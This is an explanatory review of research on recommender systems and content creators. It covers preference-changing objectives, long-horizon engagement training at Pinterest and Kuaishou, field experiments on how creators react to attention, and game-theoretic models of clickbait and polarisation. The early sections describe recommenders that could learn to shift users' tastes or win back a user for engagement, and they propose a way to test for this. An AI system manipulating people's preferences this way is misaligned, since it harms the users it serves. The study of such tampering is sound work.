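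Clickbait has the opposite pattern. It gets a click now but makes users trust the feed less later, and a recommender with a short horizon isn't penalized for that loss of trust. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon can remove the incentive for some kinds of influence but make others possible or worthwhile.

They also compare eight objectives that a designer might choose when preferences can change, and find problems with all of them. If the objective uses a user's initial preferences, someone who starts out as a conspiracy theorist will get conspiracy videos forever, and the system will be rewarded for winning him back if he loses interest. If it uses his final preferences, the système can convert him to anything he ends up enjoying. A more cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the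 user would be at least as well off as if it had not acted. In Bob's case, the only option this allows is leaving him alone.

Choosing between these objectives is a moral question, because it means deciding which version of a person should count. The framework also can't directly represent meta-preferences, because it scores outcomes by a person's preferences but doesn't score changes in those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest adding a way to score these changes.

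### Long-horizon training on real platforms

Companies train recommenders on more than the next click. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Pinterest that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a whole session. In a live test on a video platform, users watched 15.8% more videos for over ten seconds than they did with the next-click recommender. Session depth rose 4.7% in sessions with at least ten interactions.

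This system probably had little chance to learn how to change users' lasting tastes. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained it in a simulator that used an existing next-click model to predict users' responses. During a simulated session, the user's recent history changes but the numbers representing her interests stay fixed. The recommender could therefore learn that watching one video makes people more likely to click on another, but not that a month of such videos would change what they like.

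*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used reinforcement learning to optimize for the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on 20% of users in late 2024, average watch time rose by 0.13% and weekly retention by 0.02%.

Other recent tests also measure effects beyond the next click, though not necessarily with reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that a Pinterest model of return visits led to about 1% more clicks over two months on saved posts that users came back to. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports gains in three- to four-week tests from rewarding a recommendation for the actions that follow it. *SWIM* (2026) reports that changing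 how Kuaishou chooses between possible lists of videos raised time in the app by 0.35% in a week.

Engagement would also rise if the recommender had become better at satisfying users' existing tastes, so none of these results is evidence of tampering. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and these tests don't measure it either.

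Large platforms probably have enough data to detect small effects. Suppose one recommendation raises the chance of a later click from 10% to 10.1%. By a standard calculation, detecting this would take about 1.4 million users in each of two groups. Kuaishou's researchers put over 20 million users in the treatment group of a live-streaming test. Learning which recommendations change a particular person would be harder, because her history contains far fewer observations.

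The definition from Kasirzadeh and Evans suggests a way to check for tampering. A company could train two copies of a recommender in the same simulator, with users' tastes changing slowly for one copy and staying fixed for the other. If the two copies then made different recommendations, the one trained with changing tastes would be exploiting its influence on simulated users. To find out whether it also influenced real people, the company could give each copy to a random group for several months, then offer both groups the same items and compare what they choose.

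## How creators respond to reach and feedback

Creators who see which of their posts did well can respond by changing how much they post or what they post. For example, a creator might post ten videos a month, five of them angry, and see that the angry ones do well. If she then posts twenty videos a month, ten of them angry, she has doubled her output but kept the same mix. If she still posts ten but makes eight of them angry, she has changed only the mix.

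Researchers know more about attention's effect on how much creators post than on what they post, because counting posts is much easier than judging their content. Comparing popular creators with unpopular ones reveals little about whether attention makes people post more, because people who post a lot tend to get more likes anyway. In the most useful studies, researchers change how much attention people get and then observe what they do.

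### A boost on Twitter

Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, report an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users who posted in early September 2021. Twitter chose a random third of these users and multiplied the ranking scores of all their tweets by 16 for about two weeks. It didn't tell them, so the extra responses were the only sign of the boost they could notice. The table compares the two groups during the boost and in the two weeks after it ended.

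| Outcome | Control group average | Difference in boosted group | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, replies and retweets received during the boost | 269 | +456 | +170% |
| Minutes on Twitter afterwards | 589 | +6.0 | +1.0% |
| Tweets written afterwards | 38.3 | +0.66 | +1.7% |
| Likes given afterwards | 145 | +2.4 | +1.7% |

Nearly tripling average engagement led people to write less than 2% more tweets. But the median user received eight responses in both groups, so most of the extra engagement must have gone to a minority of accounts.

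Dividing the six extra minutes by the 456 extra responses gives less than one second per response. Mummalaneni and colleagues consider this calculation unreliable because users differed in how much engagement they gained and how they reacted to it. They used machine learning to estimate the effect for each user from past activity, country and other traits. On average, one more response led a user to spend 8.4 extra seconds on Twitter over two weeks. For the most responsive 1% of users, the estimate was over 2.12 minutes. These users tended to have older accounts and slightly more followers, but to use Twitter on fewer days.

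The 8.4-second estimate is easy to misuse. Multiplying it by 456 gives more than an hour, but boosted users spent only six extra minutes. Both numbers could be right if an extra like has a large effect on people who rarely get any and almost none on people who get thousands. The individual estimates are also uncertain. For at least a quarter of users, the model implies that an extra response reduced their time on Twitter, which seems more likely to be noise than a real effect.

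A boost raises a post only relative to other posts, so multiplying everyone's scores by 16 would have left Twitter's ranking unchanged. The boosted group was only about 0.8% of active users, so other users lost little reach, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about how creators react to losing it. It also measured only how many tweets people wrote, not whether they changed what they wrote about.

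### Going viral on Reddit and TikTok

The response looks far larger in *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023), which examines two billion posts on Reddit, a collection of forums where most people are anonymous and the platform doesn't pay for posts. The paper counts a post as viral if it ranked in the top fifth by upvotes, Reddit's version of likes. In the month after a viral post, creators published 183% more posts a day, compared with creators whose posts had not gone viral. Among nine thousand TikTok creators, the increase was 190%.

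Both groups had posted at similar rates before the viral post. The increase also came suddenly and then faded, which would be unexpected if the creators had simply been getting better at making posts. However, something else could have caused both the viral post and the increase. For example, when a popular game comes out, a fan may post a clip that goes viral, but would have posted more clips that month anyway.

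Srinivasan studied Reddit users who had just had a hit, whereas the typical boosted Twitter user got no more likes than usual, so these numbers don't show that Reddit users are a hundred times more responsive than Twitter users. Srinivasan also cites a large Facebook experiment in which 10% more feedback led people to create 0.7% more posts.

A separate experiment on Reddit tested much smaller amounts of attention. Srinivasan used a thousand automated accounts to comment on the posts of randomly chosen users, and tracked about 90,000 people for a week. The language model behind ChatGPT wrote the comments. Three added comments led people to write 15% more posts, but six had no effect.

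The likely reason is that six comments looked suspicious. Other users more often downvoted the comments in this group and accused their writers of being bots. When Srinivasan separated comments by how the community received them, well-received ones increased posting and badly received ones reduced it. This result is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the random comparison because the forum and the original post also affect whether people downvote a comment.

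The Reddit data also suggest that attention has diminishing returns. The first 20 upvotes increased posting substantially, while the next 200 added comparatively little. If so, dividing 220 upvotes equally among eleven creators would produce more new posts than giving them all to one. A platform that wants a large supply of content therefore has a reason to give newcomers some reach even when established creators would get more clicks.

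### When Facebook hid the news

People might also post less when they lose attention. Srinivasan cites the example of mainland China's block of Wikipedia. Contributors outside the block could still edit, but they wrote less after losing part of their audience.

In February 2021, Facebook began testing ways to show users less political content, and it expanded the policy over the next three years. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from 2016 to early 2025. They estimate that average reactions to a news post fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, from about 2,400 to 520. The starting point was unusually high because it included the 2020 election, but reactions still fell by about two-thirds compared with the period before that.

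The decline is hard to attribute to people losing interest in Facebook, because reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose by 78% over the same period. When Meta ended the policy around the start of 2025, average reactions to news rose from 633 to 1,193 per post, though the beginning of Donald Trump's second term may have contributed.

Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw the posts. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) has data on views for a group of major news outlets and political influencers. Average views fell 27% in the three weeks after Facebook announced an expansion of the policy in July 2022, while engagement per view hardly changed. This supports Talaga and colleagues' view that Facebook was showing users less news, and that users' interest in the news they saw had not collapsed.

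Even so, the news organisations' output on Facebook stayed stable or rose throughout, and weekly changes in the number of posts barely correlated with changes in reactions.

This could be because a newspaper writes articles for its own website and subscribers anyway, and sharing a link on Facebook takes almost no effort. Posting less would save it little work even if most of the audience had disappeared, whereas an unpaid Wikipedia contributor may have few reasons to continue without an audience. Talaga and colleagues note that smaller and local outlets might react differently from the national ones they studied. The number of links on Facebook also doesn't measure how much journalism an outlet can afford to produce.

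### How volume can change the mix

Even if every creator keeps making the same kind of content, the mix on a platform can change because some creators start posting more than others. Suppose angry writers and calm writers each supply half of the posts on a forum. The feed starts giving the angry writers more attention, and they post 15% more, as people did after three comments on Reddit. The angry share of all posts then rises from 50% to 53.5%. If they posted only 1.7% more, as in the Twitter experiment, it would rise to 50.4%.

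The recommender then has more angry posts to choose from, even though no writer's style has changed. The effect could be larger if the calm writers also became discouraged and left. Neither the Twitter experiment nor Srinivasan's measures of posting test this directly, because they don't compare the tone of what people wrote before and after. A direct test would need to track both the total number of posts of each kind and the mix within each creator's work.

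### Learning to express outrage

The clearest evidence that feedback can change what a person posts concerns moral outrage. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the others about a passenger who was dragged off a plane. The researchers trained software to recognise tweets that expressed anger or disgust at a moral violation and blamed somebody for it.

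In one study of Twitter users, doubling the likes and shares that a person's outrage had earned predicted a 2–3% increase in their outrage the next day they tweeted. For someone who writes ten outraged tweets a day, this would mean about one more every four days.

The analysis adjusts for how much people tweeted overall and for the feedback their other tweets received, so this is a change in what they tweeted, not just in how much. The change also seems fairly specific to outrage. For negative tweets in general, the relationship was weaker among the politically engaged users and absent among the others.

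But Brady and colleagues could not randomise the likes, and they accept that this part of the research doesn't establish cause and effect. A scandal that develops over two days could produce many likes on the first day and more outrage on the second, even if the likes had no effect. Their results held up when they controlled for events that affected everyone on a particular day, but this wouldn't account for a controversy confined to one user's circle.

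They suggest that the small effect could grow over time. This would require each increase to last and to keep earning more likes than people expect. Users who had been tweeting for longer responded less to recent feedback. They may have already learned what their followers liked, in which case the daily estimate misses a larger change early on, or their habits may have become fixed.

Two experiments, each with 120 people, provide the causal evidence that the Twitter data lack. Participants chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to post to an imaginary network. When outrage earned more likes, people chose it more often as the experiment went on. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for half the participants, who learned to choose those instead. Likes could therefore, in principle, make people calmer if calm posts earned more of them.

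The setting was artificial, because the researchers told participants to get as many likes as possible and gave them ready-made tweets. The experiments show that people can learn which tone earns likes, but not that they would adopt it when writing their own posts.

They also found that people learned from what others posted. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from their new network. Those who saw mostly outrage were much more likely to start by choosing outrage, before they had received any likes. A recommender can therefore influence creators through the examples it shows them as well as the reach it gives them. The Twitter data fit this, as people in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage and responded less to likes. However, people who enjoy outrage may also choose to follow extreme accounts.

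### What newsrooms cover next

Journalists' professional norms might keep them from chasing likes. Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023) tested this in *Metrics in action*, using 2.23 million Facebook posts by 29 news outlets from 2015 to 2019. They used software to group the posts into about a thousand topics, then checked whether an outlet covered a topic more the day after its posts on that topic had done well.

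Big stories attract readers and are still covered the next day whether or not editors look at the metrics, so Mukerjee and colleagues adjusted for how much the outlet, and all the outlets together, had covered the topic the day before. After this adjustment, doubling a topic's relative engagement predicted that coverage would increase by 0.02 standard deviations. The relationship was no longer statistically significant after four days.

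An average of this size suggests that Facebook likes had little control over the news agenda. The increase varied across the 29 outlets and was largest for Breitbart, a right-wing site, at 0.07 standard deviations. Right-wing outlets were generally more responsive, especially on partisan topics, but a handful of them accounted for most of this pattern.

The evidence is mixed on whether engagement metrics push newsrooms towards celebrity gossip and lifestyle stories. The main analysis found no significant difference between how outlets responded to entertainment and how they responded to other topics, but outlets did respond more to entertainment when the analysis used longer periods and broader topics.

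Later work has tried to provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. *Introducing the Bartik Instrument to Assess the Relationship between Audience Engagement* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Rongxin Ouyang on 2.2 million Facebook posts and 4.5 million tweets from the same years. A Bartik instrument typically uses general trends to predict local outcomes. Here, it might predict an outlet's engagement from the topics it usually covers and how popular those topics have become elsewhere. Ouyang found that engagement and news output influenced each other, with differences between outlets that a few ideological outliers may explain. The method removes some of outlets' influence on their own engagement, but a topic often becomes popular everywhere because of an important event, which would also lead editors to cover it.

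*Social Media and Newsroom Production Decisions* (Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer, 2022) found that a story's popularity on Twitter increased the coverage it received in mainstream media. The size of the increase depended partly on whether an outlet had a paywall.

Metrics may also influence coverage in a way these methods would miss, by validating what journalists already do. Ben-Menachem (2026), in *Clickbait Crime News?*, interviewed 58 crime reporters in 40 American newsrooms to study how this can happen. If crime stories reliably get clicks, an editor has one more argument for continuing to run them. Coverage would then stay the same when it might otherwise have changed, and a study of day-to-day changes would not detect the influence.

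### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", giving more priority to posts from friends, family and groups and less to publishers' posts that people only read or watched. The evidence that this change made creators angrier is weaker than you would expect from how often it is used as an example.

*Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how sharing changed. It uses data from Facebook on how often users in five political groups saw and shared particular links between 2017 and 2019. Shaw measured how much a person's reshares reached politically similar users rather than different ones, and this measure rose by 117% around the time of the change. Users who saw news from outlets on their own side became more likely to share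 it. Unreliable mainstream outlets also gained engagement relative to reliable ones.

These findings concern what users shared. They imply that an outlet could now gain more from partisan or unreliable stories, but they don't show that any outlet produced more of them. Mukerjee and colleagues included 2018 in their study, but they pooled all five years and didn't compare outlets' responsiveness before and after the change. Talaga and colleagues found no marked change in how often news organisations posted.

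The evidence about creators comes mostly from Facebook's internal documents. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that employees had written that Facebook changed its ranking partly to reverse a decline in engagement, and that political parties in Europe had complained about the change. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

If that estimate is accurate, it describes a much larger shift than Brady or Mukerjee and their colleagues found. Parties employ people to study what works on Facebook, so they may well adapt faster than ordinary users. But the figure is the party's own, and parties have an incentive to blame an algorithm for negative campaigning. Poland was also approaching two elections in 2019, and parties tend to attack one another more before elections anyway.

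Researchers could check whether the ranking change made the party's posts more negative by classifying its posts on Facebook and Twitter before and after January 2018. If negative posts increased much more on Facebook, the ranking change would be a likely cause. If they increased equally on both, the elections would be a better explanation, unless the party was copying its Facebook posts to Twitter.

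### Headlines after the 2022 announcement

Newspapers often give the same article different headlines in print and online, and comparing the two is another way to look for a change of direction. Shen matched print and online versions of articles from eleven American newspapers and compared them before and after 19 July 2022, when Facebook announced that it was reducing political content for more users. Shen measured slant using phrases more common among Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

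Before the announcement, the gap in slant between the two versions grew by 0.71 points for each point of slant in the print headline, compared with 0.41 points in the three weeks afterwards. The emotional tone of online headlines did not change in the same way, and neither did the number of posts. Shen repeated the test on randomly chosen dates without an announcement and found no significant effect. This is the most direct evidence that losing reach led professional creators to change what they posted but not how much they posted.

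However, moving closer to print did not make online political headlines more neutral. In another of Shen's regressions, each point of slant in a print headline predicted 0.34 points of slant in its online version before the announcement and 0.62 afterwards. Editors seem to have kept more of the print wording, including its slant. This fits Shen's explanation that they had less to gain from rewriting headlines for Facebook, but less well with the idea that the old algorithm had been making political headlines more extreme.

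The measure of slant is also crude. In Shen's example from The New York Times, an online headline about a plan to repeal "the Affordable Care Act" scores −7.17, which is strongly Democratic. The print headline, about a plan for dismantling "the Care Act", scores zero. Few readers would think the first was more biased, and an editor might have shortened the name just to save space. With only eleven newspapers, the statistical uncertainty may also be greater than the published margins of error.

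The result is good evidence that a platform can affect how newspapers package their stories, but much weaker evidence that it affects their politics. It provides no evidence about which stories they chose to report.

### What payment could add

So far the rewards have mostly been attention. According to Srinivasan, in 2023 Reddit, Facebook and Instagram didn't directly pay ordinary users for posts, TikTok and Snapchat shared revenue only with very successful creators, and YouTube and Twitch shared it more widely. Creators can also earn money from brands. Posting increased by similar amounts after viral posts on Reddit and TikTok, which suggests that people don't need the prospect of money to post more, although the users of the two platforms differ in many other ways.

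Payment lets a platform influence what creators make more precisely, because the platform can attach conditions to it. Suppose a creator can make either ten 30-second videos a week or four two-minute ones, and each video gets 5,000 views. She prefers making the short ones. The platform then offers $2 per thousand views, but only for videos longer than a minute. If she switches, she earns $40 a week and posts 60% fewer videos but 60% more minutes of video. In a study that counted only posts, payment would appear to have reduced her output.

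The new format might also change her subject. A joke that works in 30 seconds may not fill two minutes, so she might turn to tutorials or personal stories. The payment rule could therefore change the topics available on the platform without mentioning any topic, even if viewers' tastes and the ranking formula stayed the same.

The effect of payment on what creators make is hard to measure when a platform pays only those who pass a certain number of followers. Creators who qualify are already more successful, and some will have changed their videos to qualify. A platform could avoid this problem by inviting eligible creators to join a new scheme in a random order over several months. Researchers could then compare the number, length, subject and tone of videos by creators already in the scheme with those by creators still waiting. If the waiting creators don't know about the scheme, they also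 won't change their videos in anticipation of being paid.

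## What creators make when they compete for recommendation

A creator's best choice depends on what other creators are making. A decent cookery channel that could thrive as the only one on a platform may fail if it has fifty competitors. Experiments such as Twitter's boost change the reach of some creators while most others behave as before, so they provide little evidence about what happens when everyone adjusts. Researchers use game theory to study how creators respond to one another.

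The usual model is a game in which each creator chooses what to make, the recommender decides who sees it, and creators earn something from each viewer and bear the cost of production. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium if no creator could do better by changing only her own choice. An equilibrium is a guess about where creators might settle, and doesn't describe how they would get there. These models hold users' tastes fixed, so any change in the available content comes from the creators.

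### Two creators on a line

Suppose 100 viewers of science videos have tastes spread evenly along a line, from 0 for pure entertainment to 100 for pure instruction. Two creators each pick a point on the line and make a video there, and the recommender shows each viewer the video closer to their taste. All videos cost the same to make.

Suppose the tastes of 100 viewers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each viewer is shown the closer of two creators. If the creators are at 25 and 75, each gets 50 viewers. If the first moves to 60, she gets everyone below 67.5, the midpoint between them. The second can then move to 59 and take everyone below 59.5. The only stable outcome is for both to be at 50, where neither can gain by moving. Each creator still gets 50 viewers, but viewers are worse off because the average distance between their tastes and the videos they see has doubled from 12.5 to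 25. The economist Harold Hotelling analysed this kind of competition between sellers in 1929.

The result depends on viewers watching whatever they get. If they instead close the app when the nearest video is more than 25 points from their taste, two creators at 50 reach only the viewers between 25 and 75, or 25 each. At 25 and 75 they reach everyone, and neither can gain by moving. If viewers tolerate a distance of 40, the creators settle at 40 and 60, and if they tolerate 50 or more, both creators settle at 50 again. In this example, fussier viewers get more variety. Both versions assume that creators know how tastes are distributed and where their rival is.

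### Quality, genre and cost

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, let creators choose quality as well as subject. As before, lists of numbers represent a user's taste, u, and an item, p, and the item's value to her is u · p. The length of p, written ‖p‖, is the item's quality, and its direction is its genre. The recommender shows each user the item she values most, and a creator's profit is

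number of users won − ‖p‖^β

where β, which is at least 1, determines how steeply costs rise with quality.

Suppose half the users care only about cookery, (1, 0), and half only about travel, (0, 1). A pure cookery video, (1, 0), costs 1 to make, whatever β is. A video about cooking around the world, (1, 1), would please each group as much as a video about that group's topic alone, but its vector has a length of about 1.41 instead of 1.

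| β | Cost of one video for both groups | Cost of two specialist videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 |

The combined video is the cheaper way to please everyone if β is below 2, and the dearer way if β is above 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that 2 is also the threshold for these groups in equilibrium. Below it, all creators work in the same genre, and above it they specialise. If the angle between the two groups' tastes is θ, the threshold is

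β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

The threshold is 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees. The more similar the groups are, the more steeply costs must rise before any creator specialises. The threshold does not depend on the number of creators.

No fixed choice of content is stable in this model. If two creators made identical videos, either could win every viewer by making hers slightly better. In equilibrium, each creator therefore picks at random from a range of content. Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret this randomness as differences between creators. With two groups and β above the threshold, the range contains infinitely many genres, since creators mix cookery and travel in all sorts of proportions. It shrinks to two genres only as the number of creators approaches infinity. Even then, each genre caters partly to both groups unless the groups' tastes have nothing in common.

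Specialising also lets creators make a profit. When everyone works in one genre, competition drives expected profit to zero. With two creators, one cookery fan, one travel fan and β = 4, each creator spends 0.5 and wins one viewer on average, which leaves a profit of 0.5.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated the threshold for real tastes, using 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. It generally fell as the recommender used more numbers to describe each person. A platform that models tastes in finer detail may therefore encourage more varied work. But the ratings contain no information about film-makers, and the researchers assumed the cost formula, so this calculation doesn't test whether creators specialise. The model also assumes that all creators have the same costs, and that both they and the platform know users' tastes.

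Generative AI could change the costs of making content. In the model in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), once every creator has access to an AI tool, none strictly prefers to work without it. Unless the tool is perfectly trained, its availability also distorts the mix of content, and no version of the model's payment scheme fully corrects the distortion.

### Making content for an estimated taste

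A real platform has to estimate tastes from noisy data. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, ask how it should do so if creators respond to the estimates. Platforms commonly use regularisation, which pulls each estimate towards zero unless there is plenty of evidence against it. This reduces errors due to chance, at the price of a systematic bias. In the model, the platform chooses the estimate û of a user's taste that minimises

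Σ (observed response − predicted response)² + λ‖û‖²

where a larger λ means a stronger pull.

For example, suppose a user's true taste is (0.8, 0.6), with the first number for popular content and the second for niche content. The platform has her responses, free of random error, to nine popular videos and one niche video. If λ is 3, it estimates her taste as (0.6, 0.15). The niche number shrinks much more because the platform has less evidence for it.

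This does no harm if the platform only chooses between an existing popular video and an existing niche one of equal quality, because she does prefer the popular one. But creators who want to be recommended will make videos that match the estimate. A video of length 1 that matches it perfectly is worth 0.92 to her, compared with 1 for a video of the same length that matches her true taste. Because the bias has changed what creators make, the platform can't repair the loss by choosing better among their videos.

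Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the best λ is lower when creators respond, provided the user mainly likes popular content. For a user who prefers niche content, the best λ is small either way. They got similar results using film ratings and Amazon product reviews, but the creators were simulated. The creators in the model also respond to the platform's estimates of users' tastes. Real creators never see those estimates, so they have to infer what the platform tends to recommend from the views and likes their own work gets, and they probably adjust less precisely.

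### Clickbait that quality pays for

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, consider creators who can attract engagement in two ways. Quality costs a lot and pleases users. Clickbait, which here includes any trick that raises engagement but annoys people, costs less. In a simple version with identical users:

utility to the user = quality − clickbait + 1

engagement = quality + clickbait

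cost to the creator = quality + g × clickbait

The 1 is the pleasure users get from content made with no effort, and g, which is below 1, is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality. The recommender picks the content with the most engagement, but users won't watch anything with negative utility.

A creator who invests nothing in quality can add one unit of clickbait before she loses the user, while one unit of quality lets her add two units of clickbait. Because higher quality lets creators add more clickbait, higher-quality content on the platform also has more clickbait in equilibrium. The table shows an example in which two creators compete for one user, who is worth 1 to whoever wins her.

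| Average for the content she watches | Engagement ranking, clickbait free | Engagement ranking, g = 0.5 | Random recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Clickbait | 1.67 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Utility to the user | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |

Random recommendation is better for users than engagement-based recommendation because creators gain nothing from putting effort into quality or clickbait, so users keep the enjoyment they get from effortless content. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for identical users when effortless content has positive utility. If it doesn't, users get zero utility under both methods. The result therefore applies more to platforms full of pleasant amateur videos than to documentaries, which nobody would make without some hope of an audience. When users differ in their tolerance for clickbait, either method can be better for them.

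More surprisingly, the middle column shows that quality falls when clickbait is harder to make, because creators have to put more of their effort into it to compete. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make them easier to game. This seems like poor advice if the aim is to help users. In the example, quality is highest when clickbait takes no effort to make, but the extra clickbait cancels out the benefit and leaves the user with nothing. The model also assumes that people can judge a video's utility before watching it, whereas much clickbait works by misleading them.

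Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If users vary widely in their tolerance for clickbait, each creator aims at one narrow group and invests little in her content, because she can't win many viewers that way.

Creators in this model know what users like and how tolerance varies among them. Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction, that quality and clickbait rise together, on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users who had rated tweets in their feeds. They measured clickbait by the anger a reader saw in a tweet and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where it was close to zero for non-political tweets. These results support the prediction only weakly, because the correlations are small and likes are themselves a form of engagement. The same pattern would appear if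 anger attracted likes but had no connection with quality.

### Slow learning and low effort

The creators so far make one item each. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study creators who keep releasing new work. The platform can't judge a new item before anyone has seen it, so it relies on each creator's record. Under a standard learning rule, the chance that it recommends a creator rises with

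η × total value of her past content to the user

where η is the learning rate. Engineers often lower η over time so that a few unusual results don't upset the estimates. That makes sense if each creator's quality is constant, but it also means that a good video today hardly affects tomorrow's exposure.

If one recommendation is worth 1 to a creator and her costs are the square of her effort, her effort in equilibrium can't exceed

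η × d / (1 − d)

where d is the value she puts on a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. Let d be 0.9 and η be 1/√t at step t. The limit on her effort is then 0.9 after 100 steps and 0.09 after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

Hu and colleagues propose penalising creators whose work falls below a set standard. Their simplest version keeps effort from falling over time, though effort is lower when there are more creators. If four creators share the recommendations equally, each expects a quarter of a recommendation per step. Effort is then worthwhile for each of them up to a level of 0.5, where the burden of 0.25 equals the expected gain. This version requires the platform to observe every creator's content after each step, including content it didn't recommend. Another version also accounts for how well the content suits different users.

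These results come from mathematical proofs rather than measurements. Creators in the model know the learning rule, look far ahead and plan all their content at the start, which few real creators do. The problem is probably smaller than the model implies on feeds such as TikTok's, where the recommender can also learn about a single video from its first viewers. A good video can then bring its creator extra reach within hours, before her record has changed much.

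### Which creators an advertising-funded platform promotes

A platform funded by advertising can sell a viewer's attention to advertisers now, or direct it to creators to encourage better work, which will attract more attention later. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) work out how such a platform would divide the attention to earn the most. Creators value exposure partly because it attracts sponsors. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast that sponsored content will provide 59% of American creators' social media revenue in 2026, compared with 24% from platform payouts.

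In the model, each creator belongs to one category, such as sport, and has an ability that only she knows. Her content's quality is her ability multiplied by her effort. The platform sometimes shows people videos that aren't worth their time. Chen and colleagues call these recommendations attention subsidies. Suppose a creator has ten keen viewers, and the platform also shows her work to five people who each lose 1 by watching it. If the larger audience encourages her to make videos worth 2 more to each keen viewer, the keen viewers gain 20 in total and the other five lose 5. The platform can turn part of the net gain of 15 into time spent on advertisements.

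Creators below a certain ability get no exposure, while those just above it get a substantial amount, a jump that Chen and colleagues call an attention cliff. Middling creators get subsidies from viewers interested in their category. The most able creators may also appear in the feeds of people who don't care about their subject, if extra exposure still makes them work much harder. Some creators of different ability make content of similar quality, because they get similar exposure and the more able ones need less effort to reach the same standard.

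Niche categories do badly because their audiences are small, so only their most able creators are worth promoting. The platform requires even more ability because it can't observe how able creators are or how much each viewer values quality. An entire category may disappear even though some people would have enjoyed it. If the platform can also pay creators, then under a further condition it motivates less able creators with exposure alone and the most able with both exposure and money. When advertising rates rise, the platform relies more on money and makes fewer irrelevant recommendations, because each minute of attention earns more from advertising.

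The model assumes that creators know how the platform will reward each level of quality, and that they can't change category. Chen and colleagues mention one testable prediction, that content further down a feed should get less attention and suit the viewer less well. Almost any sensible ranking would produce that pattern, so it would be weak evidence for the model. A sharp jump in exposure between creators of nearly equal ability would be better evidence, but platforms have to give newcomers some exposure to find out how good they are, which could make the jump harder to detect.

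### Engagement from people who dislike a post

Creators can win viewers by matching their tastes, but in politics they may also get a response from people who disagree with them. *Posting Politics* (2025), a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, models two creators who can attract engagement from both sympathisers and opponents. With enough hostile engagement, the creators' political positions move apart even if neither they nor their audience are polarised.

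In an invented example, 100 people hold political views from 1 (far left) to 5 (far right), with 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 people at the five positions in order. Two creators each choose a position for a post. Each person likes the post closer to her own view, and if a group is equally far from both posts, half of it likes each one. Each person also writes two angry replies to the post further from her view if it is at least three steps away. The recommender rewards likes and replies equally.

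| Positions | Responses to first creator | Responses to second creator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 and 5 | 110 | 110 |

The first creator gains by moving from the centre to the far left, where she loses 30 likes but provokes 60 angry replies. The second then does best on the far right. Once they are at opposite ends, neither can gain by moving back. If the audience held the same opinions but was less ready to argue, and people wrote only one angry reply each, the first creator would gain nothing by leaving the centre.

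There is some evidence that people respond this way. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes research using Twitter, Facebook and online experiments, which found that people were more likely to interact with political content that challenged their views than with content that matched them. The dissertation adds interviews with creators, including media staff for members of Congress. Interviews can show whether creators think about hostile reactions this way, but they can't measure how much those reactions have changed political content as a whole.

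The example also assumes that creators don't mind abuse. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, assume that most creators do mind it, and get a different kind of polarisation. Suppose 70% of users are on one political side, and a creator values a friendly reaction at 1 and a hostile one at −0.5. If a post reaches 100 people and all of them react along party lines, a creator from the majority gains 55 and one from the minority loses 5. Doubling the reach doubles both numbers, so it encourages the majority creator and discourages the minority one.

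Neutral moderation can affect the two sides of a debate unequally. When a platform removes abusive posts, civil posts from both sides get more exposure. Creators in the majority post more, while those in the minority expect more hostility and may stop. Personalised feeds protect minority creators by showing their work mostly to sympathisers, but this also narrows their reach. Bao and Liu extend the model so that abusive users enjoy negative reactions, and moderation still affects creators on the two sides differently. They don't test the model on data about what creators posted.

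Which assumption fits better probably depends on how a creator earns money. In an interview published by Stanford University (2025), a researcher who studies influencers says that rage bait is especially common among creators who live on platform payments, because they earn from views whether viewers are pleased or furious. Rage bait alone is usually not enough to make a lot of money in the long run.

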